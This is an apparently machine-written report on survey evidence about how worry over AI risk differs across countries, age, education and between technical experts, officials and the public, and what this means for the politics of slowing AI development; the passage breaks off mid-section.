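# How gaps between elite and mass opinion on AI risk shape the politics of slowing development

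## What counts as an elite, as worry and as slowing AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising images. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI into ordinary life, and people then argued about its dangers and whether governments should slow its development. Researchers, company heads, officials and ordinary citizens fear different things about AI. These differences matter politically because a law that slows AI needs voters who want it, as well as politicians, advisers and firms who will draft, enforce and obey it.

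In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that less educated people were more worried about AI in about half of the 25 countries they covered. The assumption that worry about AI is concentrated among the educated therefore needs testing, which requires defining who "the elite" are, what they are worried about, and what slowing AI would mean.

### Four elites

Technical experts are people who research or build AI. No register of them exists, so pollsters have to compile their own lists. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) contacted authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences and received 1,013 usable replies from people living in the United States. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) invited people who had posted AI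 papers to an online repository and analysed 4,260 responses from around the world.

Company leaders, meaning those who run the firms that develop the most capable AI models, are too few to poll, so most evidence about their views comes from their public statements. The closest survey evidence covers corporate leaders in general. In April 2026, according to the research group Just Capital (2026), 90% of corporate leaders and 70% of the US public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years.

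Policymakers are a varied group of elected politicians, their staff and government officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed county, municipal and township politicians. In 2023, 55% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative, up from 35% in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. More than half also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These local politicians are very different from the former under secretaries and retired generals in surveys of national security professionals.

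The educated public consists of ordinary citizens with a university degree or, in surveys that span many countries, schooling above a level the pollsters choose. They have no special knowledge of AI and no direct say in decisions about it, but they are numerous. Students are a similar group but not a perfect substitute.

An opinion gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups' answers to the same question. Its sign can depend on which elite is compared with the public, so a claim that elites worry more or less than the public is unclear unless it specifies the elite. When McClain and colleagues asked about AI in daily life in 2024, 15% of technical experts and 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited, which puts the experts 36 points below the public. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll from March 2026, 86% of adults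 with a four-year degree were very or somewhat concerned about AI, against 80% of all adults, which puts the degree holders six points above the public. Each comparison is sound within its own poll, but one gap should not be subtracted from the other because the polls used different questions.

### Three kinds of worry

The most widely quoted figure on AI and public opinion measures general unease. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share choosing "more concerned" at 52%, up from 37% in 2021. Respondents don't specify what concerns them, so this share includes both people who dislike talking to a chatbot about a phone bill and people who expect AI to end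 civilisation.

Fear of specific harms is a narrower kind of worry, and the gap between technical experts and the public varies by harm. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about job loss, while 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. People also distinguish harm to society from harm to themselves. Among Quinnipiac University's respondents, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

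Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and cannot be stopped, with human extinction as the extreme case. The best-known test of opinion on this danger is whether people agree with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading researchers and company heads signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls on the statement, in which 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. But agreeing takes little conviction, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can consistently agree, as can someone who had never thought about it before being polled.

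Survey results look very different when people name their own worry. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk, another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 11% named malicious use. The other 93% may still think loss of control is possible, since the question asked only for their top worry. Security officials who consider the risk directly can sound much more alarmed. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half of that group put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they find acceptable.

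Merging the three worries produces nonsense about experts in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from the US public, ran two rounds of its panel in spring 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the public gave 35%. So the experts were more hopeful about AI and also more inclined to expect a disaster from it. (The threshold is fairly low, and forecasters mostly had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind, so this is closer to a specific harm than to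 loss of control.)

### Ways of slowing AI

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development. The mildest form is a conditional limit, which lets developers continue only while they meet safety requirements. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Majorities in both US parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch directly addresses loss of control, while safety standards can cover that risk or only everyday harms, depending on who writes them.

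Licensing goes further by requiring a regulator's permission before a company puts a system on the market. Fortune (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has called for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. Licensing suits specific harms because a regulator can test for harms it already knows about. It suits loss of control less well if companies need a licence only for release, since a system could go wrong inside the company during training. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

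Under a temporary pause, developers stop training more capable systems for a fixed period or until some condition holds. The aim is to gain time, which appeals both to people who fear loss of control and to people who want workers to have longer to retrain. Experts give this reasoning some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the experts were comparing two hypothetical worlds with very different AI, not estimating what a pause would achieve or what would happen when it ended.

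A ban on AI smarter than humans has no built-in end date. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, reported public support for one in Britain, where voters wanted far stricter rules than their government did. Such a ban would do more than any other policy for people who fear extinction, but it might do very little for people who fear for their jobs, since today's systems and somewhat better ones would stay on sale.

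Residents who block a local data centre, a large building full of the computers AI runs on, may slow AI without meaning to. Quinnipiac University found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% favoured one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The only other reason the pollsters offered was noise, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents also object to AI itself.

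General unease has no policy of its own in this range, and uneasy people might support any of these measures or none. Trust seems to affect which. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, separated softer policies, which slow development without direct enforcement, from stronger ones, which ban it outright. In their 2023 US survey, people who trusted the government more were likelier to favour both kinds, and people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. (A compulsory pause fits neither box neatly, being enforced but temporary.)

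### Reading the surveys

A representative survey starts from a random sample. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the adult population on traits such as education, party and race. Expert surveys cannot do this because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and had a response rate of 7.6%. Their results describe the people who replied, who may care more about AI's social effects than those who didn't.

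Of those who replied, 81% were men. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Part of any gap between experts and the public may therefore be a composition effect, meaning that it exists only because the two groups differ in gender, age, education or party.

Pew Research Center's 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so its 52% is compatible with anything from about 50% to 54%. The same question produced 50% in 2025. If that year's margin was similar, the margin on the change is about 2.5 points, so the two-point rise could be sampling error. The rise from 37% in 2021 is far too large to be sampling error.

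Comparisons between subgroups are shakier still. Quinnipiac University's poll contains two education gradients, or changes in an answer as education rises, that run in opposite directions. Graduates were more likely than other adults to be concerned about AI (86% against 77%) but less likely to think it would do more harm than good in their daily lives (51% against 58%). The margin of error is 3.3 points for all 1,397 respondents. If the sample were split into two equal halves, it would be about 4.7 points for each half and about 6.6 for the difference between them. The actual margin on the difference is a little larger because graduates are fewer than half of adults. The nine-point difference in concern exceeds that margin, but the seven-point difference on harm barely does, if at all.

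Question wording can matter more than any of this. In March 2026, 80% of US adults told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI; in June, 52% told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited. The June figure was lower because Pew's respondents had to weigh concern against excitement, and 37% of them chose "equally". Surveys of experts can have wording problems too. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, panelists estimated what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but the write-up presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, since a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects the panel to be almost unanimous either way, could sensibly answer "close to zero". The organisers corrected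 the description and maintained that their main findings stood.

Counting or excluding "don't know" answers can change which education group appears more worried. When Quinnipiac University asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, 46% chose "don't know enough", including 49% of those without a degree and 40% of those with one. Poushter and colleagues note that in several of the countries where less educated people were more worried, they were also less likely to answer. Suppose that 40% of less educated people say they are worried, 40% say they are not and 20% give no answer, while all graduates answer and 45% of them are worried. Graduates are the more worried group if everyone is counted, but less educated people are more worried, by 50% to 45%, if only those who answered are counted.

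### From opinion to politics

Even a perfect poll would leave out much of what decides policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Campaigners already argue about how to raise it, and the strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is to talk to the public less about catastrophe and more about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. A cue is a signal from a trusted leader, party or expert that people use to form an opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research finding that people follow their own party's politicians on polarised issues and rely less on the substance of the argument. A veto point is a place in a political system where someone can block a decision, such as a court, a referendum or a member state of the European Union.

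Imagine two countries where 60% of adults want AI slowed down. In one, the worried are mostly people without degrees, whom no party courts on this issue, and the country's AI researchers tell ministers that the fears are overblown. In the other, the worried include researchers, civil servants and many voters from both main parties. A pollster would report the same number for both. Does it matter for a slowdown who is worried, as well as how many?

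## Who worries about AI, country by country, and why

In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI in daily life. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) combines 28,333 interviews outside the United States with the answers of 5,023 Americans. Pew surveyed people by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, face to face in ten others, including India, Kenya and Brazil, and through standing panels in Australia and the United States.

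### Concern in 25 countries

Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited than concerned" was the most common in none.

The share of people mainly concerned about AI was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). It was lowest in South Korea (16%), India (19%), Israel (21%), Nigeria (24%) and Turkey (26%). The low figures have different causes. Most South Koreans (61%) were equally concerned and excited. Israel had the largest share of people mainly excited, at 29%. About a quarter of respondents in India gave no answer, as did about a fifth in Turkey and Nigeria. Among Turks who answered, about a third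 were mainly concerned, a larger share than in Germany, Japan or Sweden.

Familiarity with AI varied even more than concern. In Japan, 53% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Awareness rose closely with national income (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Kenyans who say AI doesn't worry them much may not have thought much about it.

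Within countries, the largest differences were by age. In 18 of the 25 countries, adults over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. Greece had one of the widest gaps, with 59% of older adults and 18% of younger ones mainly concerned. Women were more often concerned than men in many countries, including Britain, where the figures were 47% and 32%. Poushter and colleagues also found that in many countries, people who go online less were more concerned. In Greece, 20% of those online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. People who had heard a lot about AI were often more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

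The Greek gaps by age, internet use and awareness overlap heavily and may largely be the same gap measured in three ways. About 68% of Greeks under 35 had heard a lot about AI, against 20% of those over 50, and the young are presumably online more too.

### Why the rankings change with the question

Two other recent polls rank countries quite differently. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports how serious a global problem Gen Z respondents (born from roughly the late 1990s on) in 33 markets considered "the dangers of artificial intelligence". They were part of an online sample of 31,960 people surveyed in July and August 2025. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First, which asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse.

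| Country | Mainly concerned, all adults, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | Dangers "very serious", Gen Z, 2025 (GlobeScan) | AI's effect on society, 2026 (GZERO Media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% | one of the two most negative |
| Italy | 50% | 13% | not polled |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% | fourth most positive |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 30% | among the five most negative |
| Nigeria | 24% | 28% | most positive |
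| India | 19% | 40% | third most positive |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% | not polled |

Only the United States ranks among the most pessimistic countries in every survey. India ranks second from the bottom for concern in Pew's survey, which asked people to weigh fear against hope. It is joint top in GlobeScan's, which asked only about the dangers, and among the most hopeful in Public First's, which asked for a forecast. These answers are compatible, because someone can think the dangers of AI are very serious, feel more excited than concerned about it, and expect it to leave society better off, much as people feel about cars. Brazil shows a milder version of this pattern, with a lot of unease about AI in daily life but optimism about what it will do for the country.

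The polls also reached different people. An online sample in India or Kenya leaves out everyone who is offline, while Pew interviewed people in person. GlobeScan's result covers only Gen Z, which probably explains some of Italy's low figure, since concern rises with age in most of Pew's countries. GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people across 33 markets, or about 970 per market, and only a fraction of them were Gen Z. A gap of five or six points between two countries could therefore easily be chance, though the gap between Japan's 12% and India's 40% is too large to be. People in some countries may also be more likely to pick the strongest answer on any subject, which would inflate the share who chose "very serious" there.

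GovAI's review of British and American polls, *What does the public think about AI*, found that the balance of concern and optimism also varied from one survey to another within a single country. So a claim that one country is more worried than another needs to state the survey question it is based on.

Outside rich countries, the widest evidence comes from the World Risk Poll, run by the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation with the polling company Gallup. In 2021, about 125,000 people in 121 countries said whether they thought AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% expected help and 28% harm. East Asians were the most hopeful, with 57% expecting help and 13% harm. In Tanzania, 62% expected harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. People in low-income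 and lower-middle-income countries were generally more likely to expect harm, according to the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

By 2026 the pattern looked almost reversed. In Public First's poll the advanced economies were the most pessimistic and Nigeria the most optimistic, and in Pew's survey the year before, only 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned. Part of this may be a real change, since the 2021 poll came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything they would call AI. But the wording also differed. The World Risk Poll's 2019 wave asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), and that phrase probably doesn't make people think of a chatbot. In that wave worry was highest in Latin America and the Caribbean,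 not in Africa. The fourth wave covered 140 countries in 2025, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists AI only among the topics of earlier waves.

### The American trend

The United States has the best record of change over time, because Pew has asked its question there every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults who were mainly concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9% over the five years.

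The overall share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64. Among under-30s, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose from 41% to 59% and then fell to 47%, so they are now less worried than the under-30s. Only people over 65, at 59%, are still more worried than the under-30s. Age no longer divides Americans in a simple way, though it sharply divides opinion in most of the other countries Pew surveyed.

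Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the change among young people. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among under-30s. Workers' fears for their own jobs have changed more slowly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of American workers who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026.

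Public First's yearly polls show a similar turn. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that in 2024, 39% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 34% thought it would make it worse. By 2026, 31% expected better and 40% expected worse. The swing was sharpest among 18- to 24-year-olds, who leaned optimistic by four points in 2025 and pessimistic by 13 a year later. Young people in Britain moved similarly. Two pollsters using different samples and questions agree on the direction of the change and the group behind it, which is stronger evidence than either gives alone.

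King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half expected something worse than a normal recession.

### Is worry concentrated among the educated?

Less educated people were more concerned about AI than more educated people in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, and Poushter and colleagues mention no country where the reverse was true. The international data on ordinary citizens mostly contradict the familiar picture of AI risk as a worry of universities and think tanks to which the rest of the public is indifferent.

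The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the survey sets a low threshold for "more education". In middle-income countries such as India and Kenya, it means at least upper secondary school, and in high-income countries it means any schooling beyond that. The comparison in India is therefore largely between people who reached upper secondary school and people who didn't, which is little evidence about the views of graduates, let alone officials or academics. The missing answers from less educated people, discussed earlier, also make the comparison less clear.

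Age also complicates the link between education and concern about AI. In most countries older people had less schooling, and they are also more concerned. Suppose that education made no difference, that 60% of over-50s and 20% of younger adults were worried, and that over-50s made up 70% of the less educated group and 30% of the more educated one. Then 48% of the less educated and 32% of the more educated would be worried, and the 16-point gap would come entirely from age. Pew compared the two education groups without adjusting for age, so age probably explains some of the difference it found.

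Internet access has a similar effect in poorer countries. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 34% of people with primary schooling or less expected AI to mostly help their country. Among those who were online, 43% did, almost the same as the 44% among all internet users, so being online seems to matter more than years in school.

Two American polls from the first days of June 2026 differ on whether worry about AI and jobs varies with education. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of 4,531 adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and that the worry was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education. A poll of 2,585 registered voters commissioned by The Center Square (2026), a news service, found that the less educated were more worried. About 40% of those with a high school education or less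 were "very concerned" about AI replacing jobs, against 36% of all voters.

The two polls disagree less than they seem to. Reuters counted everyone who worried at all, while The Center Square's education gap is in the share who were very concerned. The Center Square's poll also seems to have asked about jobs in the respondent's community as well as their own, since 72% of people over 65, most of them presumably retired, said they were concerned. And a four-point gap is small when a sample is split by education. Fear for jobs seems about as common among graduates as among other Americans, and perhaps a little less intense.

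In the Reuters poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about jobs in their household. Democrats attract more graduates, but the party gap is weak evidence that graduates worry more than other people, because graduates' party loyalties are mixed. If Democrats made up 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else, with Republicans as the remainder, a 14-point party gap would produce an education gap of only about two points.

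Among Americans, differences in opinion by education and income depend on the question. In Quinnipiac University's poll, graduates were more concerned about AI in general than non-graduates, but less gloomy about their own lives. Income divides people strongly when the question is about their own work. In an Ipsos poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, 40% of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, against 19% of those earning less than $50,000, according to Semafor. Few at any income level thought workers would benefit most. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 6% expected workers to be the main beneficiaries.

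The American results suggest that, roughly, graduates worry at least as much as others about what AI will do to society, while people with less education or income expect more harm to themselves. This pattern fits Quinnipiac's two questions and the Ipsos result on pay, and loosely fits The Center Square's figures. It fits the Reuters poll badly, because that poll asked about people's own households and found no gap. The pattern also covers only one country. For the United States and most of Pew's countries, the evidence does rule out the idea that concern about AI belongs mainly to the educated.

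### Fear of losing control

None of these questions was about extinction or AI that escapes human control, and educated people might still be the ones who fear those outcomes most. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This isn't a fall from 46%, since people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Only 6% of the 2026 voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

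People outside the United States share this worry. Public First surveyed people in 15 countries and found that losing control of advanced AI was one of their most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". So the fear has spread well beyond the researchers who first wrote about it, though people mean different things by it, and some may be thinking of films.

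Data on how fear of uncontrollable AI varies by education are much scarcer. A German government survey in June 2023 asked 1,506 people whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and recorded whether their education was low, medium or high. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used the data to examine which beliefs go together with support for legal limits on AI, rather than which groups are most afraid. It summarises earlier research as finding that younger and more educated people tend to be more optimistic about AI, while older and less educated people are more sceptical or fearful, but that research covers attitudes to AI in general.

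The closest thing to a direct comparison is a pair of polls on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, in which the more educated group, Harvard undergraduates, was about 30 points less likely to agree than US voters. But the polls were a year apart, and age could account for a good part of the gap, since young Americans were calmer about AI at the time. In Pew's 2024 survey, 39% of under-30s were mainly concerned, against 51% of all adults. The statement is also about priorities, so a student may think extinction possible but disagree because they rank other problems higher.

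The little evidence there is weakly suggests that more educated people are less afraid of losing control of AI. The views of researchers and officials who work on AI differ from the public's in ways that a university degree does not predict.

### Why some people worry more than others

To separate overlapping traits, researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how an attitude differs with one trait among people who are alike on the others. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, applied it to a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults. The sample matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race, but it came from a commercial panel, not a random draw. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, including a robot doctor recommending cancer treatment, faked recordings in an election, and the loss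 of a job they had trained for. They also rated their support for further development of AI, whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and whether its effects would be good or bad.

People were most worried about faked election material, with almost 40% "extremely concerned". Being a woman was associated with 0.27 points more concern on the seven-point scale, and having used a tool such as ChatGPT with 0.26 points less. Each additional point of trust in science to solve problems was associated with 0.17 points less concern. People who thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI were more concerned, and people who wanted Silicon Valley left free to innovate were less concerned.

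Education's effect on concern was close to zero and could easily have been chance. But with each step up in education, support for developing AI rose by 0.08 points and the belief that benefits outweigh risks rose by 0.11, and both results were unlikely to be chance. So among people equally worried about AI, those with more schooling will on average be keener to see it developed. That matters for a slowdown because people would have to give up benefits as well as avoid harms.

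To estimate the effect of education, Palm and colleagues compared people with the same experience of AI and the same trust in science. If education makes people more likely to use AI, and using it calms them, the regression attributes that calming effect to use rather than to education. The result rules out a large effect of education through other routes, but graduates as a group could still be less concerned.

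Personal use is the explanation researchers mention most often, but it also has the most problems. In this study it had the largest effect on support for AI (0.86 points), and Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. But they surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether using a chatbot reassures people or whether people who already like the technology are more likely to try it. The trend over time doesn't fit well with the idea that use reassures people, because most American adults under 30 use chatbots and their concern has risen fastest. Graduates in the Reuters poll were much more likely than others to use AI regularly (50% against 34%), yet about as worried about jobs. Use may have two effects that partly cancel out, making AI less mysterious while showing people how much of their own work it can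 do.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that 66% of people across the countries they studied intentionally used AI regularly, but about half didn't feel they understood it.

Gender was the only background trait that Palm and colleagues found to be related to all four of their measures. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 35% of women and 43% of men worldwide expected AI mostly to help. Palm and colleagues controlled for how often people used AI, so the gap they found cannot come only from women using it less. They cite other research that points to the small share of women who build these systems and to women's greater worry about effects on their children and their own safety. These reasons are plausible, but including gender in a regression doesn't test them.

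The evidence on income is mixed. In Palm and colleagues' study, higher earners were slightly more concerned about the eight outcomes, by 0.04 points for each step up in income. In the Ipsos and Center Square polls, poorer people were more pessimistic about work. Both findings can be true, because only one of the eight outcomes was about losing a job, and people with good salaries may have more attention to spare for risks such as faked election videos. People whose jobs are more exposed to AI are not consistently more afraid of it. White-collar workers are more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI at work, and the highest earners are the most hopeful about what it will do to their jobs. Semafor also reports that Black workers were more likely than white workers to predict that AI would replace their job.

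Trust in government is probably the best candidate for explaining differences between countries. In India, 19% were mainly concerned about AI and 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, compared with 47% and 22% in Greece. Poushter and colleagues found the same link among individuals: people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Cremaschi and colleagues cite studies from Southern Europe and Latin America in which fear of losing jobs to AI was strongest where trust was low, which fits the high concern in Italy, Greece and Brazil. The direction of cause is again unclear. Trust in government may make people less worried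 about AI, or people who like AI may think there is little for regulators to get wrong.

Americans' worry about AI may depend on whether they trust whoever governs. In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, counting independents with the party they lean towards. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans about jobs, by 14 points in the Reuters poll and ten in The Center Square's. In May 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, Palm and colleagues had found no link between party and concern. If worry does follow trust in whoever governs, the gap should shrink or reverse when the presidency changes parties. The polls used different questions, so this explanation is still a guess, but a later poll can check it.

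National optimism about technology is the weakest of the explanations. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested in its 2021 results that people are more hopeful in countries that lead in AI, such as South Korea and Japan. But the United States has the leading companies and some of the most worried citizens, and Economics Observatory notes that people in other English-speaking countries are nearly as worried. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to the expectation that AI will bring growth and opportunity, and the high pessimism in rich countries to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. On that account, people judge AI by how it might affect their own economic prospects. That would explain why American pessimism has grown most among people who are just starting work, although nobody has yet followed the same people over time to see whether their job prospects changed before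 their opinions did.

Trust also affects whom people would want to set limits on AI. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people with more education were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI, while European supporters of right-wing populist parties were less likely to. Europeans without a degree may well be more worried about AI than those with one, but less willing to let the EU regulate it.

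## How far experts, company leaders and policymakers differ from the public

How much people worry about AI depends heavily on whether they work on it, but little on whether they have a university degree. The best evidence comes from two 2024 surveys for Pew Research Center, in which McClain and colleagues asked the same questions of 5,410 US adults in August and 1,013 technical experts between August and October. They published the comparison in April 2025.

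### Pew's paired surveys

To find experts, McClain and colleagues listed everyone who spoke or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS, a leading academic conference on machine learning, trade events such as the AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit, and meetings on the ethics of algorithms. The list had 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Very few answered the first invitations, so Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the message and added a $25 gift card. 12% took part.

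Of the experts Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% worked at a private company and 40% were still students. People who build the most capable models can therefore be only a small part of the sample. The public survey also had a low response rate, about 3% after counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or dropped out of it, but weighting makes up for some of that.

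Both groups predicted how AI would affect ten areas of American life over the next 20 years. These are the shares who expected a positive effect.

| Area | US adults | Technical experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| School education | 24% | 61% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% | 28 |
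| The environment | 20% | 36% | 16 |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% | 15 |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% | 13 |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

The table counts only hopeful answers, so it makes experts look more optimistic about politics than they are. Among experts, 61% expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public. For news, the figures were 56% and 51%.

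Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs (39% against 64%), even though they were more likely to expect it to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). The two groups agreed about cashiers. A third of experts thought the total number of jobs would hardly change, so many of them presumably expect new jobs to replace the lost ones.

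Experts were also far more likely than the public to think AI would benefit them personally (76% versus 24%). Among the public, 43% expected harm and a third weren't sure. Experts may also misjudge how often other people encounter AI. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast host Wiblin that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said they did.

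Experts and the public have similar views on AI regulation. Among experts, 56% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as were about six in ten of the public. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, or in the government to regulate it well. Experts disagreed more among themselves than with the public about the companies, since 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in them, compared with 39% of those at private firms.

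### Newer comparisons

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index takes its main comparison of experts and the public from Pew. It reports that the two groups disagree on nearly everything except that AI will hurt elections and relationships, which overlooks their agreement on regulation. The index also includes an Elon University survey about AI's effect on human abilities by 2035. US adults were more likely than experts to expect mostly negative effects on decision-making (48% versus 30%) and on social and emotional intelligence (51% versus 34%), but about equally likely to expect them on mental well-being (55% versus 53%).

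The index also includes a 50-state survey from 2025 that reports results by education. Among college graduates, 46% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, against 34% of people with a high school education or less. Nearly equal shares of the two groups thought it would go too far (26% and 27%). The less educated group was instead more often unsure (38% against 28%).

A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), looks more closely at why experts and the public reach different verdicts. It compared 119 academic AI researchers with 1,100 German adults. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, on how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The scenarios included AI teaching students, deciding court cases and destroying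 humanity. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026, but Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that the answers date from early 2023.

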